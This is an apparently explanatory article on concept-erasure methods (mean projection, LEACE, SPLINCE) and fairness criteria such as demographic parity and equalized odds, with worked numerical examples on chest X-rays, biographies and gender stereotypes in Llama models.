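Z predicts W correctly 90% of the time, so H(X | Z) is 0.47 bits. The eraser in the table outputs only whether the two labels agree. It outputs "same" for 90% of the examples in both groups, so the output is independent of Z. Together with Z, the output determines X, so it keeps all 0.47 bits of information about X that perfect erasure allows. But half of the "same" examples have W = 1, as do half of the "different" ones, so the output contains no information about the task.

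This happens because the ceiling counts all information about X equally. The example also satisfies both conditions of Simai and colleagues' theorem, with W as the content U, and violates only the assumption that U is independent of Z. If the labels were independent, the four rows would be equally common, the ceiling would be 1 bit, and the eraser could reach it by outputting W.

An eraser designed for the task could do only slightly better here. Any prediction that is independent of Z matches Z half the time, because the two values of Z are equally common. W differs from Z on 10% of examples, so the prediction can match W on at most 60% of examples, compared with 100% from the original representation.

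Whether an eraser can reach the ceiling also depends on the data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that X takes finitely many values and that each value occurs in only one group. The groups must then have the same list of probabilities, in any order, so that each value in one group can share an output with an equally likely value in the other. In the table, both groups have the list 90% and 10%. If the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser must merge or randomise some values and falls short of the ceiling. The researchers' experiments on synthetic data followed this pattern.

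### The erasure funnel

Many applications can tolerate some leakage. The erasure funnel ε(u) is the smallest possible leakage, I(X′; Z), for an eraser that keeps at least u bits about X. An exact formula is hard to obtain, but Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use known bounds:

max(0, u − H(X | Z)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(X; Z) / H(X).

The lower bound implies that every bit beyond the ceiling must be a bit about Z. The upper bound corresponds to a crude eraser that outputs X for a random share of examples and a blank for the rest.

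In the example above, H(X) is 1.47 bits and I(X; Z) is 1 bit, since X contains Z. If the eraser must keep 1 bit about X, the bounds put the smallest possible leakage between 0.53 and 0.68 bits. Outputting the task label W keeps exactly 1 bit and leaks 0.53 bits, which is the lower bound, so no eraser that keeps this much information about X can leak less about Z.

### How the cause of the correlation matters

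These limits apply when X′ must be independent of Z across the whole dataset. That requirement is sometimes wrong, and causal reasoning helps to decide when.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies counterfactual invariance, a property users usually want from a predictor. A predictor has this property if its output stays the same when someone changes Z and everything Z causes, but nothing else. For example, naming a different actor in a film review should not change the predicted sentiment. Counterfactual invariance is hard to test directly because datasets rarely contain both versions of an input. However, it implies independence conditions that researchers can test, and which condition it implies depends on how the data arose.

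**The label causes the features.** For example, a reviewer forms an opinion W of a film and then writes about it. The parts of the text that Z doesn't influence still reflect W, so they correlate with Z whenever W does. Among reviews with the same opinion, this correlation disappears. A counterfactually invariant predictor therefore has to be independent of Z within each class. Requiring overall independence would force it to discard information about W.

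**The features cause the label.** For example, readers see a review and then vote on whether it was helpful. If W and Z correlate only because some third factor influences both, the parts of the text that Z doesn't influence are independent of Z, so an invariant predictor is independent of Z overall. If they correlate because the choice of examples depended on both W and Z, an invariant predictor is again independent of Z within each class. This last case also assumes that the correlation is "purely spurious", meaning that once Z is known, only the parts of X that Z doesn't influence carry information about W.

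Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, tested a similar correspondence on census income data. They added an artificial protected attribute as Z and biased the data in three ways:

- With measurement error, Z affects the recorded label but not the true one. For example, race may influence whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it.
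- With selection on the label, W and Z both influence who enters the dataset.
- With selection on predictors, X and Z influence who enters it.

For each dataset, they built a counterfactually invariant predictor and measured how far it was from satisfying three conditions. The third, calibration, requires W to be independent of Z among examples with the same prediction.

| Source of the correlation | Overall independence | Within-class independence | Calibration |
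|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Zero means the condition holds. Each predictor meets the condition the theory assigns to it and clearly violates the other two, even though all three predictors ignore Z in the intended sense.

In their results with measurement error, the invariant predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). So when erasing a bias appears to lower accuracy, part of the drop may come from the model reproducing less of the bias in the labels.

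### Independence is weaker than invariance

Counterfactual invariance to Z implies certain independence conditions, but *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing Z changes the output. For example, the output of the eraser that outputs whether W and Z agree is independent of Z, yet changing Z while keeping W fixed flips it every time. An independence test can therefore show that a predictor is not invariant, but passing the test is weak evidence that it is.

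Within-class independence is also harder to enforce than overall independence. In *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) point out that conditioning on the class W splits the data, and small training batches have few examples to split. The chest X-rays include only 170 images that show a tube but no collapsed lung, so a random batch of 100 would contain fewer than one on average.

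Their solution does the difficult part before training. It uses a separate set of examples to estimate how features of Z depend on W, then subtracts this prediction from those features. During training, it penalises any dependence between the representation and the remainder. With sufficiently flexible features, the exact penalty is zero only if the representation and Z are independent given W. The method also works when W is continuous, such as a quality score.

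### Length and quality

Answer length and answer quality are unlikely to be independent, and even the direction of their correlation may vary. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and longer answers tended to score much higher. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models strongly preferred shorter answers in mathematical reasoning. These correlations are with the models' scores, not with true quality, but they suggest that an eraser fitted to one kind of question could remove the wrong mixture of length and quality from another.

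Better measurement may not resolve this, because the available labels are unreliable. *CoLD* (2025), which studies reward models that score mathematical reasoning, argues that the training labels are biased towards wordy answers and that unbiased labels are practically impossible to obtain.

The causal direction is clearer for reward models, since raters read an answer before they judge it. If length only distorts their judgement, it causes measurement error, and the reward should be independent of length overall. If longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, the correlation is not purely spurious, and these results no longer determine which condition to impose. Both are probably true to some extent. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained reward models with a penalty on either overall or within-class dependence on length, and both versions did better than an ordinary reward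 model with a length penalty. That comparison gives little reason to prefer either condition.

The assumption that content is independent of length fails for ordinary answers, because adding content usually adds length. Researchers can make it more plausible by padding answers without adding substance, as Fein and colleagues did for their mathematics questions. But an eraser fitted to such data learns the features of padding, which may differ from the features that make natural answers long.

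### Gender and profession

In Bias in Bios, the share of women varies between occupations, so the gender and profession labels are dependent. The content includes the profession, so it also depends on gender. Simai and colleagues' central assumption therefore fails on one of their benchmarks, although their eraser still kept profession accuracy at about 74% while nearly hiding gender.

People usually have a profession before anyone writes their biography, so in this dataset the label causes the features. According to the theory, within-class independence is then the condition to use. It also fits the usual measure of bias on this dataset, the true-positive-rate gap, which compares men and women who have the same profession.

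It is less clear what gender causes. Anthis and Veitch raise this problem for race, asking whether a defendant of another race would have had the same education, job and neighbourhood. On a narrow view, gender determines only the pronouns, names and similar wording in a biography, and everything else can stay. On a broader view, it also influences education, career and how others describe the person's work. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant predictor can use only inputs that Z does not influence. If gender influences every part of a biography, the only invariant predictor gives the same answer for everyone.

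## Can the bias be hidden both overall and within each task class?

An eraser can hide Z across the whole dataset, as standard linear erasers do, or only among examples with the same task label. Ideally it would do both. For a task with two classes, this is impossible when W and Z are correlated, unless the edited representation loses its information about the task.

### Why the two goals conflict

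Suppose a linear score for a collapsed lung averages 1 on images with a collapsed lung and 0 on the others, whether or not the image shows a chest tube. Within each diagnosis, the average score is unrelated to the tube. But 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without, so the overall averages are 0.88 and 0.11. The score predicts the tube only because it predicts the diagnosis. An eraser that hides the tube overall has to make the two overall averages equal. If the average score still differs between diagnoses after that, it must also differ between images with and without a tube in at least one diagnosis.

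He and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose that β is not 0 and that the edited representation X′ linearly guards Z. Then no linear score computed from X′ can differ on average between the task classes and also have the same average for Z = 1 and Z = 0 within each class. The proof assumes such a score and derives a contradiction:

1. Let g₁ and g₀ be the average scores for W = 1 and W = 0. By assumption, these averages are the same in both Z groups.
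2. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of examples with W = 1 in the groups Z = 1 and Z = 0. The average scores of the two groups are then g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) and g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀).
3. These differ by (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀), which is β(g₁ − g₀).
4. Linear guardedness makes this difference 0. Since β is not 0, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score does not differ between the task classes after all.

The covariance decomposition gives the same result for the representation as a whole. After erasure, Cov(X′, Z) is 0, so the within-class part must cancel the task part, p(1 − p)β(ν₁′ − ν₀′), where ν₁′ and ν₀′ are the class means of X′. If these means still differ, X′ carries a linear signal about Z in at least one task class. This applies to every eraser that achieves linear guardedness.

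### The same conflict in fairness research

Researchers in fair classification knew of this conflict before concept erasure existed. A classifier satisfies demographic parity, also called independence, if its predictions are independent of Z, so both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. It satisfies equalized odds, also called separation, if its predictions are independent of Z within each task class, so both groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity. According to the survey *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a score for a binary W can satisfy both only if W and Z are independent or the score is useless for predicting W.

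If a yes-or-no classifier has true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f in both groups, a group with a share π of positives receives positive predictions at the rate f + π(t − f). The rates of the two groups therefore differ by β(t − f), where β is the difference between their shares of positives. This is 0 only if the groups have the same share of positives (β = 0) or the classifier flags healthy lungs as often as collapsed ones (t = f).

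He and colleagues extend this to erasers that make X′ fully independent of Z by applying the argument to every function of a score, such as whether it exceeds a given threshold. Under full independence, any score, linear or nonlinear, that is also independent of Z within each task class must have the same distribution in both classes, so it cannot distinguish them.

The conflict is less severe when the task has more than two classes. Suppose that 20% of both men and women are surgeons, 50% of women and 30% of men are nurses, and everyone else is a teacher. A score that depends only on whether someone is a surgeon hides gender overall and within each profession, but it doesn't distinguish nurses from teachers. With k classes, the class averages of a score can vary in k − 1 independent ways, leaving aside the overall level, and hiding a binary Z rules out one of them. None remain with two classes,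 while 26 of 27 remain with the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios.

### The offset that guardedness forces

A linear score that stays informative after erasure must cancel the difference that W alone would create between the Z groups. He et al. show that if the task classes are a distance d apart in both groups, examples with Z = 1 must score βd lower, on average, than examples with Z = 0 and the same task label.

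In the worked example with two coordinates, the task classes are 0.78 apart within each Z group after mean projection. With β = 0.8, the offset between (W = 0, Z = 0) and (W = 0, Z = 1) is 0.62. For the chest X-rays, a tube must lower the score by 77% of the gap between collapsed and healthy lungs. The reader then scores treated collapsed lungs as much healthier than untreated ones.

If the gap differs between the groups, the general condition is

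m₁ − m₀ = π₀d₀ − π₁d₁,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores for W = 0 in the groups Z = 1 and Z = 0, and d₁ and d₀ are the gaps. The offset among healthy lungs can therefore disappear, but only if the gap is about eight times as large without a tube as with one. The score would then reveal the tube among the collapsed lungs instead.

### Predicting the loss of accuracy

The offset does not change how a score ranks two examples with the same Z, since it moves both equally. When Z differs, it produces the factors 1 − β and 1 + β given earlier. To turn these into AUROCs, He and colleagues assume that scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in all four combinations of W and Z. Let Δ = d/σ be the separation of the task classes within a Z group, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The AUROC is then:

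- Φ(Δ/√2) if both examples have the same Z;
- Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) if the positive example has Z = 1 and the negative one has Z = 0;
- Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) if the positive example has Z = 0 and the negative one has Z = 1.

The √2 is there because the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 σ.

In the worked example with noise of 0.5, Δ is 1.56 after erasure. The first row of the table shows the pairs that follow the correlation, and the "before" column uses the first coordinate alone.

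| Positive example | Negative example | Share of pairs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | Z = 0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Z = 0 | Z = 1 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Z = 1 | Z = 1 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Z = 0 | Z = 0 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| All pairs | | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Pairs that follow the correlation account for 0.27 of the total loss of 0.28, so a test that compared only examples with the same Z would miss nearly all of it.

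The loss depends strongly on β. Repeating the calculation for weaker correlations gives:

| β | AUROC for pairs that follow the correlation | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

In this example, the overall loss is roughly proportional to β², because a larger β increases both the offset and the number of pairs that the offset harms relative to the number it helps. When the correlation is weak, the two kinds of pairs are almost equally common, so most of the harm cancels out.

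The AUROC also depends on the separation Δ. If Δ were 10 instead of 1.56, the pairs that follow the correlation would still have an AUROC of 0.92 at β = 0.8. Linear guardedness therefore always forces an informative linear score to leak Z within a task class, but it reduces accuracy only slightly when the classes are far apart.

The formulas can also estimate the loss before erasure, using the AUROC within the Z groups of the original representation. In the worked example, this gives an overall AUROC of 0.67, slightly above the true 0.64, because mean projection also reduces the separation within each group. He and colleagues checked the formulas on simulated data, using the AUROCs within the groups after erasure. Across 27 settings, the predicted loss from pairs with different Z was off by 0.003 on average and by 0.011 at most. With only about 31 examples per dimension, the prediction was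 0.017 to 0.029 too high, because an eraser fitted on so little data equalises the group means less completely on new examples and so causes a smaller loss.

### Independent labels are not enough

If W and Z are independent, the two goals do not conflict, because a representation that contained only W would hide Z both overall and within each class. But an eraser that hides Z overall may still leave it detectable within a class.

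The extreme case is the earlier coin-flip example, where X is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of W and Z. Mean projection and LEACE delete nothing, because X averages 0.5 in both Z groups. But X equals Z when W = 0 and 1 − Z when W = 1, so the covariance between X and Z is positive in the first class and negative in the second, and the two cancel in the average.

In that case, X alone is uninformative about the task, but the problem also affects useful predictors. Suppose a classifier predicts W perfectly when Z = 1 and flips a coin when Z = 0. Half of its predictions are positive in each group, so they are independent of Z, and 75% of them are correct. But among the examples with W = 1, it predicts positive for every example with Z = 1 and for only half of those with Z = 0.

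Hardt and colleagues make a similar objection to demographic parity. A company could satisfy it by accepting the same percentage of applicants from each group, even if it chose qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. They add that this can happen without bad intent if the company has little training data about one group.

### What a nonlinear reader can recover

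Linear guardedness constrains only linear scores, so a nonlinear reader may recover task information that a linear reader no longer can. For example, suppose a coordinate is always 0 when W = 0 and is equally likely to be +1 or −1 when W = 1, regardless of Z. Its average is 0 in both classes, so a linear reader cannot use it, but its square equals W. LEACE and mean projection can leave such a coordinate unchanged. In He and colleagues' experiments, small neural networks lost much less task accuracy than linear readers.

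Nonlinear readers cannot always recover the task. In the worked example, only one coordinate remains after erasure, and the probability that W = 1 rises steadily along it. The linear score therefore ranks the examples as well as possible, and no nonlinear reader can exceed an AUROC of 0.64. Where nonlinear readers do recover the task, nonlinear probes may recover the bias in the same way. A linear eraser's protection and the loss in task performance it forces both apply to linear readers.

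### The price of demographic parity

If predictions must be fully independent of Z, no choice of reader avoids the loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the error rates in the two Z groups then sum to at least |β|. Both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate r, but their true shares of positives are π₁ and π₀. The error rates are therefore at least |π₁ − r| and |π₀ − r|, which sum to at least |π₁ − π₀|.

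In the worked example, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.8. The groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is at least 40%, which matches the maximum accuracy of 60% derived earlier for the same labels.

When one group is small, a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about most of that group. For example, it could diagnose every X-ray without a tube correctly and give positive predictions to only 11% of the X-rays with one. It would satisfy demographic parity but be wrong about 77% of the X-rays with a tube. Its overall error rate would be about 6%, because only 7% of the images show a tube.

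Partial erasure reduces the lower bound on the sum of the error rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) gives this bound as |β| minus the total variation distance between the groups' representations, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event. At β = 0.8, allowing a distance of 0.3 reduces the bound from 0.8 to 0.5.

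Under within-class independence, the lower bound on the errors falls to 0, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions is β(t − f), so it can never exceed the gap |β| already in the labels. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pursuing equalized odds through the representation does not widen this gap beyond the one in the labels.

### Arguments for each goal

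Hardt and colleagues prefer the within-class goal because demographic parity rules out even perfect predictions when W and Z are correlated. They also argue that equalized odds gives developers a reason to collect better data, since a more accurate classifier satisfies it more easily. He and colleagues make an argument about privacy in medicine. Anyone who knows that a patient had a collapsed lung can already guess that the patient may have had a chest tube, so hiding the tube overall reduces diagnostic accuracy to conceal something people could guess from the diagnosis anyway.

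These arguments assume that W is a label worth predicting. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) use hiring to examine the case where it is not. Applicants' records may understate the abilities of one group, or the groups may differ in ability because of unjust differences in schooling. Either would be a natural reason to require demographic parity and accept the loss of accuracy, but Hertweck and colleagues argue from two counterexamples that the causes of a difference are not enough to decide whether to require it. American employment practice already uses an approximate form of demographic parity, in which hiring one group at less than four fifths of another's rate can be treated as a warning sign of discrimination.

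The choice between the two goals also depends on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues tested both on text classifiers by penalising either overall or within-class dependence on Z during training. In one experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews according to an artificial Z and trained classifiers to predict the review score. The label causes the text in this case, so their theory favours the within-class penalty. Changing the marks flipped 1.4% of predictions with that penalty and at best 2.8% with the overall penalty, which greatly reduced accuracy when it was strong. On other reviews where the label causes the text, the overall penalty even made classifiers more sensitive to changes in Z. But when classifiers predicted readers' votes on whether a review was helpful, a task where the text causes the label, performance fell less with the overall penalty as the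 correlation changed.

For reward models, the main difficulty is the quality of W. The task label is usually a rater's choice between two answers, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* applies its within-class penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. If raters chose some answers just because they were long, a reward that reproduced their choices perfectly would incur no penalty and would still be biased toward length. Requiring the reward to be independent of length overall would remove that bias, but it would also remove any reward for content that makes an answer both longer and better.

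## Can a projection erase the bias and keep the task's covariance?

Mean projection and LEACE damage the task partly because neither uses W, the task label. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE (Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation), does use it. Like LEACE, SPLINCE removes the covariance between the representation X and the bias label Z, but it also preserves the covariance between X and W exactly. The method was named SPLICE in the first version of the paper.

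### The two constraints

An affine eraser with matrix A meets the SPLINCE constraints if

A Cov(X, Z) = 0 and A Cov(X, W) = Cov(X, W).

The first constraint is linear guardedness. When both labels are binary, the covariance with the bias label is a multiple of δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the bias groups' means, and the covariance with the task label is a multiple of γ = ν₁ − ν₀, the difference between the task classes' means. The constraints then become Aδ = 0 and Aγ = γ, so the projection doesn't change the difference between the task classes' average scores for any linear score.

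The second constraint fixes both the direction and the length of the task covariance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the length is a weaker requirement in general. An eraser could preserve the length by shrinking the task signal along one direction and inflating it along another that a frozen reader doesn't use.

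No matrix can meet both constraints if δ and γ are parallel, since it would have to both delete and keep γ. By the covariance decomposition, they are parallel when the within-class part C is zero or points along the task direction. They are also parallel whenever only one coordinate of X differs between the groups. For labels with more than two values, a matrix can meet both constraints exactly when no nonzero combination of the columns of Cov(X, Z) equals a combination of the columns of Cov(X, W).

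If δ and γ are not parallel and X has more than two dimensions, many matrices meet the constraints. SPLINCE is the one that changes X the least, measured by the same average squared distance that LEACE minimises. Holstege and colleagues prove that this solution is unique.

### The formula and its geometry

For binary labels, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all subtract a multiple of the same vector δ. Apart from a constant shift, each has the form

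r(x) = x − δ · hᵀ(x − μ), with hᵀδ = 1.

The vector h determines how much of δ to subtract from each input, and it is the only difference between the three:

| Eraser | h is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Mean projection | δ |
| LEACE | Σ⁻¹δ |
| SPLINCE | Σ⁻¹(δ − kγ), where k = (δᵀΣ⁻¹γ) / (γᵀΣ⁻¹γ) |

Up to scale, the weights Σ⁻¹δ give the best linear predictor of Z, and Σ⁻¹γ the best linear predictor of W. LEACE therefore estimates Z from x and subtracts δ in proportion to the estimate. SPLINCE first subtracts just enough of the predictor of W from the estimate to make the estimate uncorrelated with W. Since hᵀγ is then 0, the eraser leaves γ unchanged.

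In the earlier comparison with shadows, δ is the direction of the sunlight. All three erasers share it, but they differ in the slope of the ground. SPLINCE tilts the ground so that a stick pointing along γ lies flat on it and coincides with its shadow. If the stick points straight at the sun, its shadow is a single point on any slope, so no solution exists. If it points almost at the sun, the ground has to be nearly parallel to the light, and other objects cast very long shadows.

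For labels with any number of values, the general matrix is

A = S V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ S⁻¹,

where S is again the square root of Σ. The columns of U span all whitened directions at right angles to S⁻¹Cov(X, Z). The columns of V span S⁻¹Cov(X, W) and every direction at right angles to both covariances. Reading from the right, the formula whitens the data, discards the part that covaries with Z, rebuilds the rest inside the space that V spans, and unwhitens.

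Preserving the task covariance makes the eraser change X more. If c is the cosine of the angle between δ and γ after whitening, the average squared change is 1/(1 − c²) times as large as with LEACE. This factor is 1 when the whitened directions are at right angles and grows without limit as they become parallel.

### The worked example

In the two-coordinate example with β = 0.8, the differences between the means were δ = (0.8, 1) and γ = (1, 0.8). With only two dimensions, the constraints leave a single matrix:

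| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| New first coordinate | 2.78 | −2.22 |
| New second coordinate | 2.22 | −1.78 |

Multiplying the matrix by δ gives (0, 0), and multiplying it by γ gives (1, 0.8) again, so both constraints hold. The task-class means are still 1.28 apart, which is the length of γ. But the matrix has large entries, so it also amplifies the noise. The remaining noise lies along the single remaining direction and is 4.6 times as large as the original noise in either coordinate.

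| Eraser | Remaining direction | Gap between task-class means | Noise, relative to the original | Gap divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | (0.78, −0.62) | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| LEACE | (0.86, −0.51) | 0.28 | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| SPLINCE | (0.78, 0.62) | 1.28 | 4.56 | 0.28 |

SPLINCE magnifies the noise along with the signal, so the task is no easier to predict than after mean projection. The task's AUROC is still 0.64, down from 0.92. The LEACE row assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

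The average readings below are for a frozen reader that uses only the first coordinate. All the erasers here preserve the overall mean of X.

| W | Z | Share of examples | Before | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1 | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 | −0.11 | −2.00 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | | | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

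After SPLINCE, the class averages are again exactly 1 and 0. Much of that gap comes from the rare examples, which now lie far outside the original range. Among the common examples, the class averages are 0.56 apart, with noise of 1.78. If the reader predicts W = 1 for any reading above 0.5, it is right 84% of the time before erasure and 60% after either eraser.

The table also shows within-class leakage, which He and colleagues prove any guarded representation with a linear task signal must contain. Among examples with W = 1, the reading after SPLINCE averages 0.78 if Z = 1 and 3.00 if Z = 0.

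### Why a retrained reader gains nothing

The equal ratios in the example follow from the earlier theorem by Holstege and colleagues: projections with the same kernel are equivalent for a linear reader retrained without regularisation. The proof needs only a few steps:

1. Let A and B be two projections with the same kernel. For any input x, B deletes the difference between x and Bx, because B(x − Bx) = Bx − Bx = 0.
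2. A has the same kernel, so it deletes that difference too. Therefore Ax = ABx, and A's output can be computed from B's.
3. A reader with weights w on A's output gives the score wᵀAx = wᵀABx. A reader with weights Aᵀw on B's output gives exactly the same score.
4. The argument also works with A and B exchanged, so the two sets of possible scores are identical. If one set of predictions achieves the lowest training loss, training finds it in either case.

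Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all have δ as their kernel, as does SAL for a binary label. INLP generally deletes other directions, so the theorem does not cover comparing INLP with SPLINCE.

The outputs of SPLINCE and LEACE determine each other, so they contain the same information about everything, including the bias Z. A flexible enough nonlinear probe can therefore recover as much about the bias after SPLINCE as after LEACE.

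Step 4 assumes that a best set of predictions exists. When a linear reader can separate the training examples perfectly, which is common if X has more coordinates than there are examples, the logistic loss has no minimum. Training then moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. Margins depend on the range, so two erasers can lead to different predictions even without an explicit penalty.

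### When the range matters

A penalty on large weights breaks the equivalence because the weights w and Aᵀw give the same score but can have different lengths. In the worked example, a reader needs weights 4.6 times as long after mean projection as after SPLINCE to produce the same scores. The usual penalty is proportional to the squared length, so it is about 21 times as high after mean projection. With a least-squares reader and noise of 0.5, a penalty strong enough to halve the weight after mean projection reduces the weight after SPLINCE by only about 5%.

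SPLINCE therefore tends to make a regularised reader rely more on what remains of the task direction. This can help, especially if the reader would otherwise rely on larger-scale features that are less relevant to the task. But a reader trained after LEACE can make the same predictions if it penalises the directions differently, so the benefit comes from a better-chosen penalty, not from extra information.

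A frozen reader can't adjust its weights. Suppose the representation has a third coordinate, x₃, independent of both labels and with a standard deviation of 1, and the frozen reader's score is x₁ + x₃. None of the three erasers changes x₃, but mean projection and LEACE shrink the task gap in x₁, so the variation in x₃ masks it. The noise in the table includes both x₃ and the original noise of 0.5.

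| | Task gap divided by noise, frozen reader | Retrained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| LEACE | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| SPLINCE | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Before erasure, the frozen reader's ratio was 0.89. SPLINCE recovers much of what the frozen reader loses with the other erasers, because it keeps the task signal at the scale the reader was trained on. A reader retrained without a penalty doesn't use x₃ and does equally well with all three erasers.

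### Classifiers with a varied correlation

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on Bias in Bios, removing gender while preserving profession, and on a multilingual dataset of toxic text, removing language while preserving toxicity. In both datasets, they varied how strongly the two labels were correlated. They report that SPLINCE outperformed the other erasers on Bias in Bios, removing gender with little damage to profession prediction.

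Varying the correlation is a good way to test the method, since the erasers should differ little when it is weak. In the worked example, SPLINCE multiplies the noise by (1 + β²)/(1 − β²):

| β | Noise after SPLINCE, relative to mean projection | Penalty after mean projection, relative to SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 20.8 |

When β = 0, δ and γ are at right angles and SPLINCE is the same projection as the other two, so its advantage for a regularised reader should grow with the correlation.

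The theorem implies that when SPLINCE beats LEACE with a retrained linear reader, the difference must come from the penalty or from how training chooses among equally good solutions. The size of the gain will then depend on the strength of the penalty, so a fair comparison requires tuning the penalty separately for each eraser.

An eraser can also look harmful on one test set and fairly benign on another with the same reader. In the example, the frozen reader's accuracy after erasure is 60% on data with the original correlation. It would be 74% if all four combinations of W and Z were equally common, because the reader is much more accurate on the combinations that are rare in the original data.

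### Professions and pronouns in Llama models

SPLINCE is a more natural fit for language models because their last layer usually stays frozen. One experiment gave Meta's Llama models prompts that mention a profession and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as continuations. Part of the difference is factual, as with "waitress", which refers to a woman by definition. Another part is stereotype, as when a model assigns "she" a higher probability for a nurse. Holstege and colleagues aimed to remove the stereotype and keep the factual part.

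To separate the two, a regression predicts the model's preference from two scores for each profession, one for its factual gender and one for its stereotypical gender. Each coefficient measures how much the preference changes with one score when the other stays the same. Ideally, erasure would bring the stereotype coefficient to zero and leave the factual coefficient unchanged. The experiment compared SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE, which have the same kernel here, so any difference in their results comes from their ranges.

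After SPLINCE, the factual coefficient can end up above the original model's. It is tempting to read this as especially good preservation, but a short calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that both scores have mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is ρ, and that the model's original preference is

fW + sZ + a remainder uncorrelated with both scores,

where W is the factual score and Z is the stereotype score. The preference, measured as the log-odds of "he" against "she", is a linear function of the last layer's representation. Its covariance with W is therefore f + ρs before erasure, and SPLINCE keeps this value while setting the covariance with Z to 0. Solving for the new regression coefficients gives

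factual: (f + ρs) / (1 − ρ²), stereotype: −ρ(f + ρs) / (1 − ρ²).

If f, s and ρ are positive, the factual coefficient has to rise and the stereotype coefficient has to become negative. The calculation is exact for the professions used to fit the eraser and approximate for others. With f = s = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the results are:

| | Factual coefficient | Stereotype coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 |
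| After LEACE | 1 | −0.5 |
| After SPLINCE | 2 | −1 |

The LEACE row shows the most favourable case for LEACE, where the representation determines the stereotype score linearly. LEACE then leaves the factual coefficient unchanged, while SPLINCE doubles it.

The covariance that SPLINCE preserves includes the stereotype's contribution, ρs. Before erasure, part of the covariance between the preference and the factual score existed only because factually female professions also tended to be stereotypically female. SPLINCE keeps the total while removing any overall covariance with the stereotype, so it amplifies the factual part. Raising the factual coefficient above its original value therefore preserves the covariance but changes how much the model uses factual gender. If the goal is to keep that use unchanged, a rise from 1 to 2 is as large an error as a fall from 1 to 0.

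An eraser that removed only the stereotype's own effect would leave a preference of fW plus the remainder. This preference would have a covariance of ρf with the stereotype score, which violates the first SPLINCE constraint, and f with the factual score, which violates the second unless ρs is 0. A user of such a model probably wants this result, but it is incompatible with both constraints when the two scores are correlated.

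The second language-model test used WinoBias, a benchmark of sentences with two professions and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In half the sentences the correct answer fits the gender stereotype, and in the other half it contradicts it. A model that relies on stereotypes is more accurate on the first half. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed the other erasers here too. A smaller difference in accuracy between the halves is only an improvement if overall accuracy doesn't fall, because a model that guessed at random would show no difference.

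### Limits

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort a model's representations when they apply it to middle layers. The size of the change may explain why. In the worked example, LEACE changes X by an average squared distance of 0.69 and SPLINCE by 6.3, although the total variance of X is only 1. A reader at the last layer computes one weighted sum, but the layers after a middle layer apply nonlinear functions to inputs that may now be far from any they received in training.

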